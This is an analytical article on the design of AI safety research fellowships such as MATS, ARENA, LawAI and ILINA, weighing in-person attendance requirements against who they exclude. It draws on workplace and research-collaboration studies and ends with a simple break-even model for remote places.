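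The ILINA Program in Nairobi was set up to bring Africans into the field. Cecil Abungu, the former constitutional lawyer whose career change Coefficient Giving funded, is raising money for it. ILINA paid each fellow $3,500 in 2024 and advertised another round in early 2026. *ILINA Junior Research Fellowship* asked donors for enough to pay each fellow $12,000, to match similar fellowships elsewhere. The program was still $79,950 short of its goal, the cost of six or seven stipends. The program reports that past fellows have joined leading organisations but doesn't say how many.

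ILINA can also choose subjects that a program in Berkeley might neglect. The topics in ILINA Program's *2025 ILINA Junior Research Fellowship* included how governments in poorer countries could influence the development of AI, which a lawyer in Nairobi may be better placed to study than a mentor in London.

### Three or four weeks in a hub

Iliad, which works on applied mathematics for AI alignment, runs taught introductions to the field that last three or four weeks. Iliad's *Announcing* gives dates for four in 2026. The August course ran for three weeks in Berkeley. The other three last four weeks each, with two in London and one in Berkeley. Iliad gives each participant $5,000 for travel and housing, and selects participants for mathematical ability.

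A few weeks can fit into annual leave, but three months can't. British employees have a legal right to 28 days' paid leave a year, but employers can count the eight public holidays towards it. Someone on the minimum could spend all 20 remaining days on a four-week intensive in London. The three-week version would leave them five days, but it is held in Berkeley. American employees have no general legal right to paid leave, and someone who takes three weeks unpaid from a $150,000 job loses about $8,700.

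Shortening a program helps people who need visas much less, because a three-week stay abroad can take as much paperwork as a three-month one. Iliad doesn't sponsor visas, though it has written letters of invitation in the past. It promises decisions within two weeks of each deadline, which leaves three to five weeks before the start. In the earlier example, the engineer in Hyderabad needed six weeks to get a British exchange visa, even with a sponsor.

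Travel also costs more per day on a short program. The Global Challenges Project, which has run short workshops in Berkeley, Boston and Oxford, can pay for travel for only some of those who ask. It advises people to improve their chances by choosing the nearest city, but none of these cities is near for someone in Nairobi. It covers ordinary visa fees for almost everyone who needs a visa, including people it turns down for travel funding, and tells applicants that asking for money won't hurt their chance of a place.

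### One week together

LawAI's ten-week winter 2027 fellowship on EU law requires all fellows to be in Cambridge for one week, from 8 to 12 February, for technical workshops and networking. LawAI strongly encourages them to spend the other weeks there too, so that they can meet its staff and visiting experts, but it considers remote work for people with compelling reasons, such as family commitments.

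The table separates time away from home from time away from a job, for someone who lives far from the program's office.

| Program | Away from home | Away from a weekday job | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| TARA | None, in a participating city | None | Free course and Saturday lunch |
| PIBBSS, Cape Town | About 3 months | About 3 months | $3,000 a month, housing, flight |
| Iliad intensive | 3–4 weeks | 3–4 weeks | $5,000 for travel and housing |
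| LawAI, if remote | 1 week | 8–10 weeks | £1,000 a week, costs of the week together |

LawAI's design therefore helps a father who can leave his children for five days more than it helps a lawyer who can't take two months off work. Fellows can finish early, but they must work full-time for at least eight consecutive weeks. A lawyer earning £80,000 a year would give up about £15,400 in salary over the full ten weeks and receive £10,000. Fellows who move to Cambridge get another £7,000 for relocation and housing, so a remote fellow probably costs LawAI less, even after it pays for the week's travel.

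LawAI reimburses fellows for that week after they submit receipts, so they may have to pay for the flight first. A fellow from abroad may also need a visa for those five days. LawAI requires fellows to attend the week. It tries to arrange remote work for fellows who are refused a visa, but an applicant who expects a refusal would have to ask whether that would also excuse them from attending.

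## Is gathering people in one place worth whom it excludes?

People can learn AI safety research without moving to a hub, as SPAR's fellows and TARA's graduates have done. Most organisers still ask fellows to come to Berkeley or London because they think people learn faster together, meet future colleagues and have fewer distractions. Whether the requirement is justified depends on how much fellows gain from sharing an office and how good the people are who can't come.

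MATS fellows share an office, meals and housing for 12 weeks. MATS says this gives them easy access to future collaborators, a better understanding of other people's research and a social network in the field. About 10% of its alumni have co-founded AI safety organisations or research teams. People tend to start organisations with someone they already know, so living and working together may help fellows find co-founders. MATS doesn't say how many of these alumni met their co-founders there.

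### What ARENA's participants say they gained

ARENA asks each cohort to rate the value of working from its shared London office. The September 2025 cohort's ratings averaged 9.7 out of 10, and 23 of its 27 participants gave full marks, according to ARENA. The May and June 2026 cohort's ratings averaged 9.4. Participants in that cohort repeatedly said they learned most about the wider field over lunch and dinner, where they met people from other programs.

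The office led to fewer introductions to employers. At the end of the 2026 bootcamp, six of the 26 participants were in a hiring process for an AI safety job, and ARENA credits two of those processes directly to their time there.

ARENA also asks participants how long they would have needed to learn each topic alone. The table shows their average answers in weeks. The bootcamp spends one week on each topic.

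| Topic | 2025 cohort | 2026 cohort |
|---|---|---|
| Basics of neural networks | 2.5 | 2.6 |
| Transformers and what happens inside them | 3.5 | 2.4 |
| Reinforcement learning | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| Tests for AI models | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| All four | 10.8 | 9.6 |

By these estimates, four weeks at the bootcamp replace about ten weeks of studying alone. But part of that difference comes from teaching assistants and programming partners, which an online course can also provide. Participants were also guessing, at the end of a course they had enjoyed. As with other surveys of participants, only people who had been able to attend answered.

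One participant in 2026 wrote that ARENA's main benefit was that "it provided the structure and motivation for it to actually happen", rather than speed. Many people need a class to keep going, though TARA held only one class a week and 19 of its 21 participants finished.

Others valued being able to concentrate, since ARENA had arranged their housing and food. But four of the 26 said the office had become so crowded that it was harder to concentrate, and several thought a 40-minute journey from their accommodation left them less time together. A program can lose some of the benefits of meeting in person if it outgrows its office or houses people too far away.

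### Software engineers who sat together

*The Power of Proximity to Coworkers* (Emanuel, Harrington and Pallais, 2026) provides better evidence on what people lose by working apart. It studied software engineers at a large American online retailer from 2019 to 2024. Before the pandemic, some teams sat together in one building, while others were split between two buildings ten minutes' walk apart. In 2020 the offices closed and everyone worked from home. If sitting together matters, the teams that had done so should have lost more from the closure than the teams that were already split.

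The researchers counted the comments engineers received when colleagues checked their code. While the offices were open, engineers who sat with their whole team got 23.9% more comments per program than those on split teams. Most of that lead disappeared when the offices closed, and the researchers estimate that sitting near teammates raises feedback by 18.3%. The two groups' feedback from people on other teams didn't diverge, so differences in their work probably can't explain the result.

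On average, the engineers were 29 years old, similar to MATS fellows, and had been at the company for 1.4 years. Young engineers and new arrivals lost the most feedback. Sitting together had no detectable effect on engineers who were neither young nor new to the company.

Mid-career fellows are older but new to the field, so they don't fit either group well. The loss fell mainly on younger engineers among men, but among women it also fell on older engineers who had recently joined. If fellowships work the same way, a 45-year-old man might lose little by taking part from home, while a 45-year-old woman might lose rather more. These are small groups within one company, and being new to an employer isn't the same as being new to a field. Still, the results suggest that requiring attendance may exclude some of the people who would benefit least from being there.

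Time together seems to have a lasting effect. Engineers who had sat with their teams before 2020 were 3.1 percentage points less likely to introduce serious bugs while everyone worked from home, and their code was better the more months they had spent together. This finding is the most relevant to a three-month fellowship because it suggests that a few months in one place could still help afterwards. MATS's terms are consistent with this, since fellows may do the extension remotely, and MATS says the extension makes up about 60% of their time in the program.

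The study also found that senior engineers who sat with their teams wrote 0.76 fewer programs a month (a typical engineer wrote about two), probably because they spent more time helping others. Mentors in AI safety are often busy researchers, so more contact with fellows could slow their own work.

A remote fellow may also affect the people in the office. When one member of a team was in another building, the teammates who still sat together gave each other 14.5% less feedback. The company's teams usually moved a whole meeting online if one person couldn't attend in person. At LASR Labs, where three or four people write a paper together, one remote member could have the same effect. MATS fellows mostly work on separate projects, so they would probably be affected less.

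Emanuel and colleagues measured comments on code, but fellows also need other help, such as advice on which question to study. The study's feedback data end in December 2020, and fellows can now ask an AI system to check their code, so they may lose less by working apart from experienced colleagues.

### Who thinks of the idea when a team works apart

Most research fellowships aim to produce a paper, so evidence from research teams is relevant too. *Remote Collaboration Fuses Fewer Breakthrough Ideas* (Lin, Frey and Wu, 2022) analysed 20 million papers published from 1960 to 2020. It classed a paper as disruptive if later work tended to cite it without also citing the research it built on. Among papers by teams in one place, 28% were disruptive, compared with 22% for teams whose members were more than 600 km apart.

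Most of that gap comes from other differences between the teams. After the researchers adjusted for field, period, team size and the individual authors, among other things, the figures were 20.4% and 19.5%. Papers by distant teams also received more citations in their first five years. So distance seems to do little harm to the finished paper.

Working in the same place may matter more for who helps conceive the research. Lin and colleagues collected statements of what each author contributed to about 90,000 papers in four journals. The same scientists helped conceive the research 63% of the time when they worked with people in their own city and 51% when they worked with people elsewhere.

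The difference between remote and local teams was larger when one author was much better known than the other. In remote teams, two authors with similar citation counts conceived the research together 33% of the time, but this fell to 23% when one had far more citations. In local teams, the rate was about 34% in both cases. A newcomer with a well-known mentor in another country could likewise end up running experiments for someone else's idea.

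The researchers acknowledge that local pairs are more likely to be students and their supervisors, which could explain part of the difference. Programs can also decide who does what. MATS, for example, expects each fellow to write a research plan, whether or not the mentor is on site.

*Disrupting Science* (Chen, Frey and Presidente, 2022), another study from the same year, points the other way. It used data on more than ten million research teams. According to the University of Oxford's *Long-distance collaboration makes scientific breakthroughs more likely*, it found that papers by remote teams have been more likely to contain breakthroughs since 2010, after better tools such as Zoom and Google Drive became available. Carl Benedikt Frey worked on both studies, so the conflict probably comes from their different methods and periods. Neither study provides much evidence about whether a beginner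 will write a better first paper in an office.

### Two days a week at home

None of these researchers could randomly choose who worked apart. Bloom, Han and Liang used birthdays to decide who could work from home in a six-month trial with 1,612 employees of a Chinese technology company, reported in *Hybrid working from home improves retention without damaging performance* (2024). Their earlier paper, *How hybrid working from home works out* (2023), explains that engineers and marketing and finance staff with odd birthdays could work from home on Wednesdays and Fridays, while those with even birthdays came in every day.

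Letting people work from home cut quitting by about a third, according to Scimex's *Working from home flexibility can improve staff retention without impacting their performance*. The researchers found no harm to performance reviews, promotions or productivity. The drop in quitting came mainly from women, non-managers and people with long commutes.

The trial doesn't support fully remote fellowships, because everyone still came in at least three days a week. A peer reviewer for Nature pointed out that the trial hadn't tested one or two office days a week. Participants were also doing their ordinary jobs, while fellows are learning new ones.

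It does suggest that a London program could let fellows work from home two days a week. Someone who lives 90 minutes from Shoreditch would save six hours of travel a week and might not need to rent a room in London, though a fellow in Nairobi would gain nothing. Everyone would still need to come in on the same days. At the American retailer, engineers came in about two days a week after the company asked for three, and those whose teammates used the same office were 1.4 percentage points less likely to introduce serious bugs than those on scattered teams.

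### If strong people already fill every place

An organiser could accept that requiring people to attend in person excludes good applicants and still see no reason to change the requirement. Applications to ARENA roughly doubled between its September 2025 bootcamp and the one in May 2026, when 571 people applied and 27 took part. If an engineer in Nairobi can't come, another very good applicant takes the place. Removing barriers would then change who enters the field without increasing the number of people who do.

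This argument is strongest when something other than the number of applicants, such as mentors' time, limits the number of places. It's weaker if the people who can't come are better than those who replace them. ARENA has seen signs of this. Although it chose 33 people from about 350 applicants in 2024, it concluded that its short notice period had "likely caused us to lose out on strong talent".

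In 2026, eight of the 35 people ARENA selected couldn't attend because of personal circumstances. ARENA had judged all eight to be better candidates than those it turned down. ARENA doesn't say what the circumstances were, and they may have had nothing to do with the program's terms.

A strong fellow may also not need the program much. Six of the 26 people who finished the 2026 bootcamp had secured full-time AI safety jobs before it began. The program may have made them better at those jobs, but it didn't bring them into the field.

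Suppose a typical fellow has a 60% chance of entering AI safety without a program, and an equally able parent who can't leave home has a 30% chance. If a place in a program raises both chances to 90%, it adds 30 percentage points for the fellow and 60 for the parent, so the parent's place does twice as much good.

But the parent may face the same barriers after the program. A lack of local jobs was the biggest complaint in the Australia and New Zealand survey. If most jobs are in Berkeley or London and the parent can't move, a remote fellowship might raise their chance only from 30% to 45%, half the gain for the typical fellow. Remote fellowships are worth more to people who can work remotely afterwards or find an employer nearby.

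### Experienced people

Another reply is that requiring in-person attendance excludes a kind of person the field needs, so even a cohort of strong people can lack such people. TARA makes this argument, saying that many skilled engineers and researchers are "locked out" of full-time fellowships abroad.

ARENA's cohorts have become less experienced in software engineering. Ten of the 33 people it chose in 2024 had worked as software engineers for more than four years. In 2026 only four of the 26 had done so for at least a year, while 12 held or were working towards a doctorate. ARENA's terms were much the same in both years, so the change probably reflects who applied and how they did in selection. The change still shows that more competition for places doesn't guarantee a better mix of people.

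Whether this exclusion matters depends on which kinds of people employers can't find. MATS calls reducing the risks from AI one of the world's most "talent-constrained" problems, but that could mean a shortage of new researchers, senior engineers or managers. Few people in a cohort of 25-year-olds will be able to run a large software project next year. If employers mostly need people who can run experiments on the newest models, the current cohorts may suit them well.

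The number of places isn't always fixed. A commenter on ARENA's 2024 report pointed to a grant of £245,895 for that bootcamp, or about £7,450 for each of the 33 participants. Answering a separate question about cost-effectiveness, ARENA said its cost per participant was relatively low because it covers only travel and accommodation. Remote participants need neither, so an organiser could add remote places for less money without taking places from people in the office, though remote participants would still need teaching assistants.

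### When remote places break even

A small model can show when it's worth replacing in-person places with remote ones. Suppose a program has 30 places and gives six of them to remote fellows who couldn't otherwise take part. They replace the last six people it would have admitted. Three numbers decide whether the program gains:

- g is how much more valuable a place would be to a newcomer than to the person they replace, if both could attend in person.
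- d is the share of that value the newcomer loses by taking part remotely.
- s is the share of value each of the 24 people in the office loses because some of the cohort isn't there.

To keep the sums simple, count a place as worth 1 for everyone who would have come in person. The program breaks even when the six newcomers make up for the six people they replace and for the loss in the office:

6 × (1 + g) × (1 − d) = 6 + 24s

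Dividing by six and rearranging gives the break-even point:

g = (1 + 4s) ÷ (1 − d) − 1

If remote fellows lose 20% of the value and nobody in the office loses anything, g is 1 ÷ 0.8 − 1, or 25%. The table gives the break-even point for other combinations.

| Loss to a remote fellow | No loss in the office | 2% loss in the office | 5% loss in the office |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11% | 20% | 33% |
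| 20% | 25% | 35% | 50% |
| 30% | 43% | 54% | 71% |

A loss of 20% is a reasonable middle guess, because engineers who no longer sat with their teammates received about 18% less feedback. But feedback is only part of what a fellow gets, so the true loss could be much larger or smaller.

Small losses among the fellows in the office matter a lot because there are 24 of them. If remote fellows have a 20% loss, a 5% loss among those in the office raises the break-even point from 25% to 50%. Taking remote fellows is therefore safer for a program whose fellows work on separate projects than for one that relies on small teams.

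The program also loses if people who would have come in person choose to stay home. Suppose two of the six remote places go to such people, and nobody in the office is affected. The four newcomers then have to make up for them as well, and the break-even point rises from 25% to about 38%. Limiting remote places to people who can't attend would avoid this, but somebody would have to judge whose reasons count.

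None of this applies to changes that bring people into the office. If a childcare allowance or an earlier offer lets a parent come to London, d and s are both zero, so the program gains whenever the parent is a better choice than the person they replace. The organiser only has to decide whether that gain is worth the money.

### Which number is least known?

The least certain number is g, and ability alone may not make it very large. Suppose applicants' scores average 100, with about two-thirds falling between 85 and 115. With 571 applicants for 30 places, everyone admitted scores above about 124. If remote places attract 20% more applicants with the same range of ability, about five of the 30 places go to newcomers. These newcomers average about 132, compared with about 125 for the five people they replace.

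Seven points is a real difference, but it isn't obviously worth 25% more. Application scores are an imperfect guide to research ability, so the true difference would be smaller. The difference would matter more if, as the commenter on AI Safety Camp's appeal argued, a few exceptional people do most of the valuable work.

How much a place changes someone's career could matter much more. In the earlier example, the parent's place was worth twice as much as the typical fellow's, which makes g 100%, well above every figure in the table. If the parent couldn't find a job without moving, their place was worth half as much, and no remote place could break even. The chances in both examples are invented, and no program has published the real ones.

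MATS could estimate d from its own records. It decides who gets an extension partly through blind reviews of fellows' work, so it could compare the scores of remote and in-person fellows. The two groups may differ in other ways, but mentors' rankings of applicants would help MATS compare fellows who started out equally strong.

To measure g, a program would have to open some remote places, because people who can't attend in person don't apply now. It could offer six in one cohort and compare the remote participants' application scores with those of the lowest-ranked people it admitted in person. It would then have to spend a year or two following the careers of the remote participants and the applicants it narrowly rejected.
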